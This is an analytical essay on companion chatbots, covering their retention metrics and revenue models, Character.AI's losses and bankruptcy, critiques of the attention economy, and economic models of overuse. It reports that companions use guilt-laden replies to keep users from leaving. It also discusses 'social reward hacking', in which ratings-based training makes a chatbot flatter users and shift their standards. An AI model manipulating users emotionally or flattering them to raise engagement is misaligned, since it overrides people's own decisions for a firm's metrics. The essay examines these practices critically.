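# Companion Chatbots and the Incentive to Keep Users Coming Back: Retention Design and User Autonomy

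## What companion apps sell and how they measure use

A companion chatbot is designed around a persistent character and a continuing relationship with the user, rather than around tasks. A person who uses a general assistant such as ChatGPT to plan a trip closes it once the plan is ready. A companion chatbot has a name, a personality, often a face and a voice, and a memory of earlier conversations, and the user returns to the same character the next day. It runs on a large language model, as ChatGPT does. In *Explaining companion chatbot*, Rijo (2026) describes three layers that turn the model into a companion: a written persona, a store of memories, and cues that make the output seem human, such as a typing indicator or a programmed pause.

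People were confiding in chatbots sixty years ago, when Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published ELIZA, a program that turned users' sentences back into questions. Microsoft launched Xiaoice, a social chatbot for the Chinese market, in 2014, and Luka launched Replika in 2017. According to *Companion AI and Ethical Design* (2026), Replika reportedly began as a "digital monument" to a friend whom Eugenia Kuyda, a co-founder of Luka, had lost.

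Replika gives each user a single companion. Character.AI, which opened to the public in 2022, lets users write and share characters, so anyone can talk to a detective, a comic-book hero or an invented boyfriend. Chai, Talkie and PolyBuzz work the same way, and PolyBuzz advertises more than 20 million characters. Large technology firms have also added companions to existing products. Meta introduced 28 AI characters across Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp in 2023, and xAI offers animated companions within its chatbot Grok. The number of active companion apps rose from 16 in 2022 to 337 in July 2025, according to *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an audit of five of them. Most earn little, as the top tenth of apps take 89% of the revenue, Rijo reports.

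### Who uses them, and for what

Estimates of how many people use companion chatbots vary widely, mostly because surveys ask different questions. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop et al., 2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 about what they use chatbots of any kind for. In the results that Pew Research Center charted, 4% named companionship, 10% emotional support or advice, and 25% fun or entertainment. Elon University's survey three months later, *The Rise of AI Companions* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026), reported a headline figure of 27%. It defined companion users by a list of purposes that includes romantic chat and company when lonely, but also amusement. Shimabukuro (2026) objected that this definition would include someone who asks ChatGPT for a limerick about their cat, and that the 27% therefore covers a much wider range of uses than Pew's 4%.

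*Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) reports that 20.2% of survey respondents had used an AI companion at least once. Of those, 31.1% had done so only once or twice, while 44% used one about weekly or more often, including 7.6% who used one daily. Roughly 9% of the whole sample were therefore at least weekly users, and 1.5% were daily users, the group for whom retention design matters most.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that some companion apps have tens of millions of active users, and that people use them mainly for fun and curiosity, and less often for companionship or relief from loneliness. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of a Reddit community devoted to relationships with AI companions, found that more users had drifted into one unintentionally (10.2%) than had sought one (6.5%). Many of those who drifted into one had started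 with a practical task. People's stated reasons for first opening an app are therefore a poor guide to why they still use it months later.

### How firms measure use

Engagement is how much someone uses an app, measured by counts such as messages sent, minutes spent and days active. These measures don't show whether the user benefited. Session length, one common measure, is the time from opening the app to leaving it.

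Retention is the share of new users who are active again after a set number of days. Suppose 1,000 people install an app on March 1. If 400 of them open it on March 2, its one-day retention, written D1, is 40%. If 200 open it on March 8, D7 is 20%, and if 80 open it on March 31, D30 is 8%. Churn is the share of users or subscribers who leave in a given period.

An app can score well on one of these measures and badly on another. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) observes that many companion apps have session lengths comparable to those of gaming platforms but high long-term churn, meaning that many users eventually leave.

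When light users leave an app, the average time per user rises even if nobody who remains talks a minute longer. In July 2025 Character.AI had about 20 million monthly users who spent about 75 minutes a day on it, according to the investor research in Sacra's *Meta's Distribution Advantage Over Character.AI*. In October 2026 its chief executive, Colin Adams, reported about 12 million monthly users and about 120 minutes a day in a sworn court declaration. The higher average doesn't by itself show that the app became much more absorbing, since multiplying users by minutes gives a nearly flat total of about 1.5 billion minutes a day in 2025 and 1.4 billion in 2026. These totals are rough because the declaration doesn't specify whether "active" means active that day or that month. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*, also points out that the declaration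 gives no date for the measurements, though the company had barred users under 18 from open-ended chat in the meantime.

### Three sources of revenue

Companion apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases. De Freitas and colleagues treat all three as reasons to keep users engaged. That is broadly right, though each makes a different kind of use profitable.

An app that carries advertising can show more ads the longer a user keeps chatting, whether or not the user is enjoying the conversation. Companion apps have a strong incentive to advertise because few users pay. Rijo cites an estimate from the ad-quality firm Deepsee.io that fewer than 5% subscribe. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried ads when De Freitas and colleagues examined them. Meta earns advertising money from its characters indirectly. Sacra describes them as a feature that can hold people's attention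 inside apps where Meta already sells ads.

A flat subscription brings in the same amount each month until the user cancels. Character.AI charges $9.99 a month whether someone writes ten messages or ten thousand, but heavy users cost it much more because the model has to compute every reply. Sacra's *Character.AI unit economics mismatch* identifies this as the core of the company's difficulty. In theory, the ideal subscriber is deeply attached to the app but sends few messages. Firms will still worry about subscribers who stop opening the app, because they are probably the next to cancel.

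In-app purchases are single payments for extras such as virtual gifts, images or additional messages. The firm earns this money when a user wants something badly enough to pay on the spot, so it can profit by making such moments more frequent. Spending on extras also has no natural limit, and a devoted user can spend many times the fixed $9.99 a month that a subscriber pays.

A small calculation shows how much money there is in keeping subscribers. Take a price of $10 a month and suppose that 20% of the remaining subscribers cancel every month. Everyone pays in the first month, 80% pay in the second, 64% in the third, and so on. The expected number of payments is

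1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 1 / 0.2 = 5,

so a new subscriber is worth $50. If the firm gets churn down to 15%, the expected number of payments is 1 / 0.15, or about 6.7, and the subscriber is worth $67. Five percentage points of churn raise revenue per subscriber by a third, without a single new customer or any change in price. (Real churn is not constant. The least attached tend to leave early, so those who stay past the first months last longer than the formula implies.)

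That calculation leaves out the cost of computing. If each subscriber costs $2 a month to serve, the margin is $8, and a subscriber at 20% churn is worth $8 / 0.2 = $40. Suppose the firm then adds a feature that cuts churn to 15% but doubles the amount of conversation, raising the computing cost to $4. The subscriber is still worth $6 / 0.15 = $40, because the extra computing cost cancels the gain from lower churn. These costs are invented, but the same tradeoff applies to real ones. A firm that relies on subscriptions does best with features that bring people back without making their sessions long. Long sessions do benefit a firm that relies on ads, provided that each minute of ads brings in more than a minute of computing costs.

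### Three families of retention features

A retention feature is any design element meant to lengthen a conversation or bring the user back. Companion apps use many of these features, which fall into three types.

Prompts to keep talking appear during a conversation, often near its end. When a user says it is time to go, the companion may reply with a reproach such as "You're leaving already?", an example from De Freitas and colleagues. Any direct effect would be on session length.

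Companion apps use scheduled or unprompted contact between conversations to raise D7 and D30 retention. The simplest form is the proactive message, which the chatbot sends without the user having written first. Daily rewards also give users a timetable for coming back. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) describes a more unusual feature on an app called Nika AI. After a conversation of more than fifty exchanges, the companion writes a journal entry that recounts the conversation and describes the companion's supposed feelings about it, so the user has something waiting to read.

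Planned activities give the user something to do with the character besides open-ended chat. OMR's *Millions in revenue with chatbots* describes a Harry Potter character on Character.AI that users could join for adventures at Hogwarts, along with other figures from the books. A continuing story can lengthen a session and give the user a reason to return.

The same feature can be good for one user and bad for another. A check-in message every evening gives someone who asked for it what they wanted, but it may be a nuisance, or worse, to someone who is trying to use the app less.

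### Character.AI: heavy use without profit

Character.AI's finances suggest that long use alone does not make a companion app profitable. Two former Google researchers founded the company in 2021. In 2023 it raised $150 million at a valuation of $1 billion, and in August 2024 Google paid roughly $2.7 billion to license its technology and rehired the founders. A year later the company had 20 million monthly users but only about $30 million in annualized revenue, most of it from subscriptions, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*.

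Management then took many of the steps that follow from the arithmetic above. It introduced ads in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026. It also stopped developing its own foundation models, adapted freely available ones and moved to cheaper chips. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), citing press reports on the chief executive's declaration, says monthly spending on computing fell from $13.8 million in 2024 to $10 million in 2025 and about $7 million in the first eight months of 2026. Revenue reached $5.3 million in August 2026, with $2.8 million from subscriptions and $2.5 million from ads.

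Computing alone cost more than the company's total revenue. Across 12 million monthly users, computing costs averaged about 58 cents per user per month, while August's revenue averaged about 44 cents. The company's operating loss was $8 million to $9 million a month.

Character.ai filed for bankruptcy protection on October 12, 2026. Its statement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), attributes the filing to "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Families had sued over the deaths and self-harm of young users, so the bankruptcy is not a clean test of the business model. However, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) interprets the filings as evidence that the business was unsustainable even without the legal costs, and the gap between computing costs and revenue supports that interpretation.

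According to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026), companion apps took in $150 million in mobile revenue in the first quarter of 2026, more than twelve times the figure for the same quarter of 2023. Character.AI's failure therefore does not show a lack of demand for the product. The company still had reason to hold on to its users while it was losing money, because it responded to its losses by adding ads, the source of revenue that depends most directly on time spent. Meta, by contrast, can run companions at a loss for as long as they help keep people on Instagram.

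On December 2, 2026, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) named the winners of the company's court-supervised auction. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC is to buy the app, the brand and the models for more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million, about three months of the company's losses at the August rate. The New York investment firm Octave Advisors is backing the buyer. Character.AI disclosed the firm's identity only when the judge required it, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. Disney is to pay a separate $20 million, mainly for a non-exclusive license to some of the company's intellectual property. The bankruptcy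 court must approve both sales and has scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8. The company expects to close the sales around December 31. The new owner will receive adult users' accounts, characters and chat histories, so that those users can continue their conversations, but will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18.

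## The attention-economy critique and the idea of user autonomy

Long before companion chatbots existed, critics accused newspapers, television and social media companies of profiting from time people would rather spend elsewhere. Their arguments apply only partly to companion chatbots. The accusation also depends on distinguishing use that a person chooses from use that the design induces, and that distinction is hard to make precise.

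### Attention as a resource

The economist Herbert Simon supplied the starting premise of the attention-economy critique in a 1971 essay on how organizations should handle information. Information uses up its recipients' attention, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". In extracts reprinted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015), Simon argues that recipients bear most of the cost of information. He suggested that his friends work out what the New York Times cost them, including their reading time. The answer usually alarmed them, but not enough to make them cancel, and Simon acknowledged that the benefits might still outweigh the costs.

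Simon also proposed that an information system saves attention only if it absorbs more information than it produces. An email filter that takes in a hundred messages and passes on two meets this test. A companion chatbot fails it, but that is hardly an objection if the user came for conversation. Simon was thinking of managers, for whom reading is a burden.

Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia, studied firms that resell people's attention. In a talk summarized in the Shorenstein Center's *The Battle for Our Attention* (2016), he traced the business to Benjamin Day, who founded the New York Sun in the 1830s. Day cut the price of his paper to a penny, filled it with human-interest stories and resold his readers' attention. *Blind Spot* (Wu, 2019) calls such firms attention brokers. Their paying customers are advertisers, so their products can improve for advertisers without improving for users.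 Wu thought this had happened to many of the big web platforms, and he advised the public to "suck it up and pay for more stuff".

The business has since become enormous. Meta and X earn about 90% of their revenue from advertising, according to Newman's *Attention Capitalism* (2026), and American adults spent well over 700 billion hours on products of this kind in 2016. Newman argues that US law contributed to this growth. For instance, courts have enforced YouTube's one-sided terms against video creators, reasoning that Google provides a free service. If he is right, legislators could make other business models more attractive.

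### Whose goals does the product serve?

None of this shows that any particular user is worse off. In his book *Stand Out of Our Light*, James Williams, who worked at Google before he turned to philosophy at Oxford, tries to show how users are harmed. He contrasts people's goals, such as learning the piano or seeing more of their family, with product teams' goals, such as more clicks and more time on site. In the chapter *The Faulty GPS*, Williams (2018) compares products built around the teams' goals to a navigation device that keeps taking its owner to the wrong address. He argues that anyone would return such a device, yet people put up with the equivalent on their phones every day.

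In a later chapter, Williams argues that the damage can go beyond lost hours. He noticed that he had begun to value "likes" for their own sake and to spend more and more time thinking up clever posts. He calls this pettiness, by which he means pursuing a low-level goal as though it were worth having in itself. He thinks it would be even worse to lose the ability to work out what one's goals are.

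Williams's comparison with a faulty GPS proves less than he wants it to, because a metric can rise when people are getting what they came for. He points out that no one wakes up hoping to maximize their time on social media. The same is true of the number of pages they turn, yet a publisher who counts pages isn't thereby working against readers. The conflict begins when a firm raises the metric in ways that do nothing for the user's own purpose. This mismatch is harder to establish for companion chatbots than for a news feed, because some users do wake up wanting to talk to the companion.

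Tristan Harris, also formerly of Google, described the techniques themselves in *How Technology is Hijacking Your Mind* (2016). He compares checking a phone to playing a slot machine, because the reward comes only sometimes. LinkedIn, he writes, exploits people's sense that they should reciprocate. It suggests contacts to one user, and the person who receives the invitation assumes the sender deliberately chose them and feels obliged to respond. Harris also addresses the objection that anyone can uninstall an app. He argues that firms make the choices they favor easy and the others laborious, so he would judge a choice by the effort it takes, not by whether it exists.

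Fortune (2016) took the essay to mean that users are helpless. Harris's examples don't show this, since they explain how a technique might work without measuring how often it does. He also concedes that some patterns arose by accident. For example, no one designed email to resemble a slot machine, and no one profits when people check an empty inbox.

Nir Eyal's *Hooked* (2014), a manual for designers, covers a similar subject. It describes a cycle of four steps: a trigger, an action, a variable reward and an investment by the user. A companion chatbot fits the cycle closely. A notification arrives in the evening (the trigger), and the user opens the app and writes something (the action). The reply is different every time (the variable reward). The user then confides something that the app stores in memory (the investment), which makes the next conversation better and the app harder to abandon.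 After enough repetitions, Eyal argues, the notification becomes unnecessary, because a feeling such as loneliness or boredom prompts the user to open the app.

Eyal thought designers should hook people only on some products, and he asked them to consider whether they would use the product themselves and whether it would materially improve users' lives. Both questions are reasonable, but the designers who answer them work for companies that gain when the answer is yes.

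### What is different about a companion

A social media feed such as Instagram's holds people's attention with material that other people made, such as a cousin's photographs or a stranger's posts about cooking. People complain when a feed changes, but they seldom grieve for the old one. Users of a companion chatbot care about the product itself. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study that found that some users grieve when an update changes their companion's personality.

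LinkedIn needs a second person to make a user feel obliged, but a companion chatbot can also create that feeling itself by telling the user how much it has missed them, and it can fit the remark to what they have told it. Older apps could use dark patterns, interface designs that steer users toward what serves the firm and against their own intentions, such as hiding the cancel button or starting the next video automatically. In a companion app, the dark pattern may be a line of dialogue, which is much harder to distinguish from the conversation the app is meant to provide.

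Subscriptions weaken the part of the critique that blames advertising. In 2016 Wu advised people to pay, and some companion users do. But subscription firms also gain from users' attachment, as Wu has since acknowledged. In *How Corporations Trap Us Inside 'Convenience Cocoons'*, an interview in Columbia Magazine, he calls emotional attachment a powerful tool for persuading people to stay, and describes using it to extract money or data as manipulative. Some in the industry are open about the aim. *AI chatbots want you hooked* (The Star, 2025) reports that Artem Rodichev, the founder of the chatbot company Ex-Human, said conversational AI should "prioritise emotional engagement" and that people spent longer with his chatbots than on Instagram, YouTube or TikTok.

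Several groups now argue that the attention economy is giving way to one based on attachment or intimacy. The Center for Humane Technology, which Harris co-founded, calls it an "attachment economy" in *Welcome to the Attachment Economy* (2026), and Project Liberty's *AI’s shift to the intimacy economy* (2025) uses a similar phrase. In the center's *The Attachment Economy Is Here. We’re Not Ready*, the researcher Zak Stein compares capturing someone's attention to getting them addicted to a substance, and capturing their attachment to drawing them into a bad relationship. A period of abstinence might help with an addiction, but someone leaving a relationship has to see it differently and will probably grieve for it.

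Stein also considers the objection that children have always had imaginary companions, such as teddy bears. He replies that a teddy bear never tries to convince a child that it is real and doesn't adapt its personality to hold the child's interest. That difference in design is real, but his account of the harm is much less well supported. He suggests that long use of chatbots disturbs the brain's "mirror neurons" and can bring on states resembling psychosis. This is a hypothesis, and scientists still dispute what mirror neurons do.

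In *Cruel companionship*, Muldoon and Parke (2025) object that companion chatbots promise intimacy while ruling out a genuinely reciprocal relationship. This objection would apply even to a companion app with no retention features, so it can't help separate acceptable features from unacceptable ones.

### Social reward hacking

AI safety research offers a more exact account of how a companion might change its user. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) describe how a user's wants and judgments shift over a long relationship with a chatbot, partly because of the chatbot. The usual aim of alignment is to make an AI system pursue human goals, and researchers often assume that those goals are stable and exist before the system does. Socioaffective alignment is the attempt to align a system with human goals while allowing for the mutual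 influence between user and chatbot.

They worry about a form of reward hacking, which means raising a measured score without achieving what the score was meant to represent. The standard example is a cleaning robot that learns to knock over vases to create more mess to clean up. In "social reward hacking", an AI system uses social and emotional cues to shape what the user wants or perceives, which increases its short-term reward but harms the user's long-term well-being. The reward might be longer conversations, more disclosure of personal information or higher ratings.

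Suppose a developer trains a companion on users' ratings of its replies. Flattering replies get slightly better ratings, so training makes flattery more common. Users get used to it, begin to find candid replies cold, and rate them lower. Ratings keep rising, and users would report being satisfied in a survey, because the training has changed the standard they judge by. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it. Kirk and colleagues consider the unintended version perhaps the most worrying, since people are at least on guard against deliberate manipulation.

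Their paper makes an argument and does not measure how often this happens. They also acknowledge that legitimate changes of preference are hard to tell from undue influence. Friends, teachers and spouses also change what people want, and most people are glad they do.

### Autonomy and manipulation

Philosophers have two main ways of drawing that line, one of which looks at the person and the other at the influence.

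In a 1971 essay on freedom of the will, Harry Frankfurt observed that people have desires about their desires. Someone chatting at one in the morning may want to continue but also want not to act on that desire. If she continues anyway, she resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict, whose own desire moves him against his will. Another person may chat just as late and be entirely content to act on the same desire. On Frankfurt's account, the two differ in whether they endorse the desire that moves them, and the time they spend chatting doesn't matter.

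Gerald Dworkin developed a related view in the 1970s and 1980s. He came to define autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's desires and to accept them or try to change them in light of higher-order values. He also required that the reflection be the person's own, not a product of deception or manipulation. This condition is essential for companion chatbots, because a user whose standards have shifted in the way Kirk and colleagues describe might sincerely endorse her use. User autonomy here means the ability to decide whether and how to use a chatbot for reasons one would endorse on reflection.

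In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in a person's decision-making. It gets around the person's judgment without their noticing, whereas persuasion openly gives them reasons and coercion openly leaves them no acceptable alternative.

Their definition doesn't easily cover guilt trips, because people often recognize them while giving in to them. Robert Noggle's account handles these cases better. He defines manipulation as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions depart from the standards that ought to govern them, whether or not the attempt is hidden. Making a person feel guilty when they have done nothing wrong is a clear example.

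### Three cases

When a user mentions a bad day at work and the companion asks what happened, most users would endorse the question. But the developer may have favored questions because they increase message counts, without the user knowing. A question can also become pressure when the chatbot keeps returning to it. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) had 22 adults talk for a month with a chatbot whose conversational goals they didn't know. Its persistent probing made some of them feel pushed. When the researchers revealed the strategies, some participants felt empowered and others disenchanted. The group was too small for the proportions to mean much, but the reactions suggest testing whether the user would still welcome a question after learning why the chatbot asked it. Users would usually still welcome an ordinary follow-up question.

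Suppose the user writes that she is going to bed, and the companion replies that it will be lonely without her. The reply gives her no good reason to change her mind. She can see the words, so the influence isn't hidden in the simplest sense, but she can't see whether the firm trained or selected such replies to delay her. The reply also plays on her decent reluctance to hurt someone, when there is no sign that anyone will be hurt. Harvard Gazette's *I exist solely for you, remember?* (2025) reports that such appeals sometimes raised engagement after a goodbye as much as 14-fold. The reply is manipulation on Noggle's account, and on that of Susser and his co-authors too if the firm's purpose counts as hidden. The verdict would be different for a user who had asked for a melodramatic character and enjoyed the scenes.

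In the last case, a user sets her companion to check in at eight every evening. She decided this in advance and without pressure, which is about the best evidence there is that she endorses it on reflection. The arrangement also resembles a remedy Harris proposed for phones in 2016, in which people choose when to receive messages and the messages are held until then. Still, she may want something different months later. The check-in respects her autonomy if she can cancel it as easily as she set it up and the companion doesn't plead with her to keep it.

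All three can raise engagement, and on a firm's dashboard they may look the same.

### Objections

Adults are entitled to absorbing pastimes, and critics of companion apps can sound as though they disapprove of this one in particular. People spend whole weekends on novels, chess and television series without anyone proposing to protect them. Neither account of autonomy justifies treating companion apps differently solely because of the hours people spend on them. But removing messages that make users feel guilty for leaving doesn't restrict anyone's choices, since users can still stay if they want to.

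The charge of paternalism is stronger when a critic decides for users what they would want on reflection. Williams comes close to this when he appeals to the regrets of the dying. Stein goes further with a rule that a machine should never be more engaging than real people, which would deny adults a product that some of them want after careful thought. To avoid the charge, critics need evidence from users themselves, such as the limits they set, the features they switch off and what they say about their use months later. The charge does not apply to children in the same way, because it rests on the rights of adults.

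Defenders of these apps can also point out that human friends ask people to stay. A friend who says "one more drink" is trying to prolong the evening, and no one calls it a dark pattern. But the friend wants company, which gives the other person a real reason to stay. Kirk and colleagues hold that current AI systems are not conscious or emotionally driven as people are, so the companion's plea has no such reason behind it. The firm that profits from the plea can also test different wordings on a huge number of people, which no friend can do.

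One anecdote suggests that people still respond socially to a chatbot when they know it is software. Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him build ELIZA for months, but after a few exchanges with the program, she asked him to leave the room.

Finally, critics may be mistaking popularity for compulsion, and the evidence gives this objection considerable support. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots. The reviewers accepted that people form meaningful bonds with them, but found that the studies did not establish either true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioral addiction. Companion apps also have high churn, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they hijack users' minds.

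This weakens the broad claims about an attachment economy more than it weakens the complaint about particular features. A guilt appeal that keeps someone up ten minutes longer overrides her decision to stop even if she has no disorder. Firms also can't cite heavy use as proof that people are satisfied, because one user may wish she had stopped sooner while another with the same hours does not. Economists have formally modeled this difference.

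## Economic models of design for more use than people want

Economists have shown when people's use of a product is a poor guide to what they want, and when a firm profits from the difference. If someone talks to a companion chatbot for three hours every night, a traditional economist would infer from her "revealed preference" that she would rather do this than anything else with the time. If this inference is right, a firm that lengthens conversations is giving people more of what they like.

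### Heavy use as a considered choice

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, applied the inference to its hardest case. By "rational" they mean that a person follows a consistent plan to get the most out of life over time. She is potentially addicted to something if using more of it now leads her to use more later. Present and future use are linked through a stock of past use, S, which grows with current use, c, and fades at a rate δ:

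change in S = c − δS

For a companion user, the stock built up by past use might consist of shared jokes and months of confidences, which make the next conversation more rewarding. A larger stock also lowers the person's well-being or earnings if the addiction is harmful, and raises them if it is beneficial. Becker and Murphy's examples of things people get addicted to include jogging, religion and other people. A rational user takes the future harm or benefit into account when deciding how much to use the companion.

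Becker and Murphy's theory of rational addiction explains some behavior that looks irrational. When past use strongly reinforces present use, a small cut leads to further cuts, so people end strong addictions by stopping abruptly. A divorce or the loss of a job can start a habit that outlasts the distress. Critics objected that real addicts are often miserable. Becker and Murphy replied that people often become addicted because they are unhappy, and would be even unhappier without the thing they are addicted to. A defender of companion apps could similarly argue that a lonely widower who chats all evening would be unhappier without the app.

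There is some evidence that addicts look ahead. Becker and Murphy cite an estimate that cigarette consumption per person fell by 34% in the 11 years after the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking. Gruber and Köszegi (2001), in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, tested this more precisely using cigarette taxes that states had enacted but not yet imposed, and found that smokers cut back in advance. But they questioned the rational model's conclusion that governments should regulate addictive goods only because of harm to other people, because someone can foresee her own behavior and still wish she would act differently.

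### When people choose more than they want

A person has a self-control problem when she uses something more than, on reflection, she wants to. Economists call her sophisticated if she expects this and naive if she doesn't. A naive user might subscribe to a companion app expecting to chat for 20 minutes an evening, and then chat for two hours. *The Depth and Reach of Exploitation* (2026) models a monopolist that sells to both types. Consumers in the model can make a mental effort to foresee their own behavior, and the firm considers how its contracts affect that effort. So a firm may have some influence over how naive its customers are.

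*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a user of an online platform as having an impulsive side and a reflective side. The user goes through posts or videos one at a time. For a companion chatbot, each item can stand for one exchange of messages.

After each exchange, the reflective side wants to continue with probability q, so the user wants 1/(1 − q) exchanges on average. Each of these is worth v to her and costs her W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. Once she has had enough, she gains nothing more but may not be able to leave. With probability p, the latest reply appeals to her impulsive side and she goes on to another exchange. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness", after the quality that makes people eat one more potato chip. The averages are:

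length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In an example with invented numbers, a user wants 10 exchanges on average (q = 0.9), each worth 3 to her, and her time is worth 1 per exchange. After the point where she would stop on reflection, each reply still keeps her chatting with probability p. The chance of at least one extra exchange is p, the chance of at least two is p², and so on, so the expected number of extra exchanges is p + p² + p³ + … = p/(1 − p).

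| Chance that a reply holds her (p) | Extra exchanges | Total exchanges | Net benefit to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 11 | 19 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 14 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 19 | 11 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 29 | 1 |

Conversations nearly triple in length while her benefit almost disappears. At p = 0.96 her expected benefit would be −4, so she stops opening the app. A product team that tracked only conversation length would see that number rise steadily until she left. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p changes, the value that maximizes engagement leaves the user with no net benefit.

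The firm in this model wants users to be happy but mistakenly treats long sessions as a sign that they are. A party host who refills whatever guests keep eating makes the same mistake with chips, which people often eat more of than they want, though not with salad. A design change can also make replies both more enjoyable and harder to leave, in which case session length and benefit to the user may rise together for a while before they diverge. It would therefore be wrong to condemn a character merely for being gripping.

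Sessions can also grow longer and worse without any loss of self-control. Suppose the companion pads out a story, so that the same user wants 20 exchanges but each is worth only 1.5. With p = 0 she still leaves exactly when she wants to, but her net benefit is 10, half what it was when the story took 10 exchanges.

Session data alone can't separate these cases, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest surveys. A firm could ask people how satisfied they were and check whether satisfaction falls as sessions get longer. It could also ask how long they had wanted to stay. The researchers warn against simply minimizing unwanted use, since someone who never opens the app has no unwanted use.

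The model treats the reflective side's preferences as the user's real ones, which is close to Frankfurt's view of the unwilling addict. It leaves out habit and treats each item as independent of the last, whereas a companion chatbot builds on what the user has told it. Its most important assumption is that the user correctly predicts how a visit will go. A naive user would keep coming back at p = 0.96 and be worse off every time.

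### How much use do self-control problems explain?

The best estimate comes from *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022), which studied smartphones and social media, not companion chatbots. According to their later policy brief of the same title, they ran the experiment in 2020 with roughly 2,000 American adults aged 18 to 64 and focused on six major platforms.

One intervention paid people to reduce their social media use for a limited time. Their use stayed lower after the payments ended, which suggests that social media is habit-forming. The other let people set limits on their own future screen time. Someone who always follows through on their plans would not need such limits, but participants who could set them used their phones substantially less. Further evidence suggested that people pay little attention to how habits form and are only partly aware of their self-control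 problems, which places them between the sophisticated and naive consumers of the theory.

Allcott and colleagues then fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that 31% of social media use would disappear if people had no self-control problems. This figure depends on the model as well as the experiment, and it would be a mistake to apply it to companion apps. Still, it is large enough to undermine the idea that time spent measures benefit. By the same estimate, more than two-thirds of use would remain, even on platforms that critics routinely call addictive.

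### Does competition help users?

Ichihashi and Kim (2022), in *Addictive Platforms*, show that whether a rival can win customers by offering a companion that is easier to put down depends on how much spare time people have. In their model, each firm chooses how addictive to make its service. A more addictive service is less worthwhile to join, but once a person has joined, each additional minute on it is more tempting. Each user sees how addictive the services are, decides which to join, and then divides her time among them. A firm earns more when users spend more time on its service.

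A monopolist gains nothing by making its service addictive if the user has very little free time, because she will spend all of it on the service anyway. If she has plenty, the firm makes the service more addictive until joining is barely worth her while.

Adding a second firm has two opposite effects. The user can refuse to join an unpleasant service and spend her time on the other one, which pushes both firms to improve. But each firm can also take minutes from its rival by being more addictive. Competition makes users worse off when time is scarce, because the total is fixed and firms can only compete for shares of it, but leaves them at least as well off when time is ample. In the example that Ichihashi and Kim plot, a user with half a unit of time gets a benefit of about 0.14 from a monopolist and 0.11 from two rivals. With a full unit, she gets no benefit from the monopolist and about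 0.07 from the rivals.

In this model, competition would eliminate addictiveness if people could join only one service. It might do the same for companion apps, since many users want a single relationship, but only if people compare apps before they become attached. Those who drift into a relationship with a companion have little chance to do so.

Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026) argues that no companion company can act safely alone, because it would lose users to competitors. The theory supports a narrower claim, that if addictive features are expensive enough to develop, firms can build so many of them that all would earn more under a common cap. One user who limits her own time has no effect on how firms design their products, but a limit on everyone's time can change what is profitable.

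Ichihashi and Kim also consider firms that charge a fixed price and earn nothing from attention. These firms choose zero addictiveness, but users may still be worse off than with free services, because paying can hurt them more than the addictive design did. In the model, users pay once, to join, whereas a companion subscription renews every month, so the firm still has a reason to make leaving difficult.

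### The cost of leaving a familiar companion

A switching cost is anything a customer loses by moving to a competitor. Economists have long argued that such costs soften competition and entrench established firms, as *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) recounts. Suppose a user would pay $60 to avoid starting again with a new companion and expects to use one for another 12 months. Her current app can then be worth up to $5 a month less to her than a rival app before she switches. The firm could use that margin to raise the price, show more ads or have the character plead with her to stay.

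Saved memories are an obvious reason why a companion can be hard to leave. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) argues that when the memories include intimate disclosures and ways of coping, leaving is psychologically as well as practically difficult. Character.AI charges for access to memory, according to *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), so some users pay for the feature that makes it harder for them to leave. A companion that seems distressed is also harder to leave. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) argues that companions engage people's urge to give care as well as their wish for comfort, so a user who leaves may feel that she is abandoning someone.

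*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, quotes one person who said, "I kept renewing the paid plan because losing access felt unbearable." The study also notes that when OpenAI replaced its model GPT-4o, some attached users protested, and the company restored access for people who paid.

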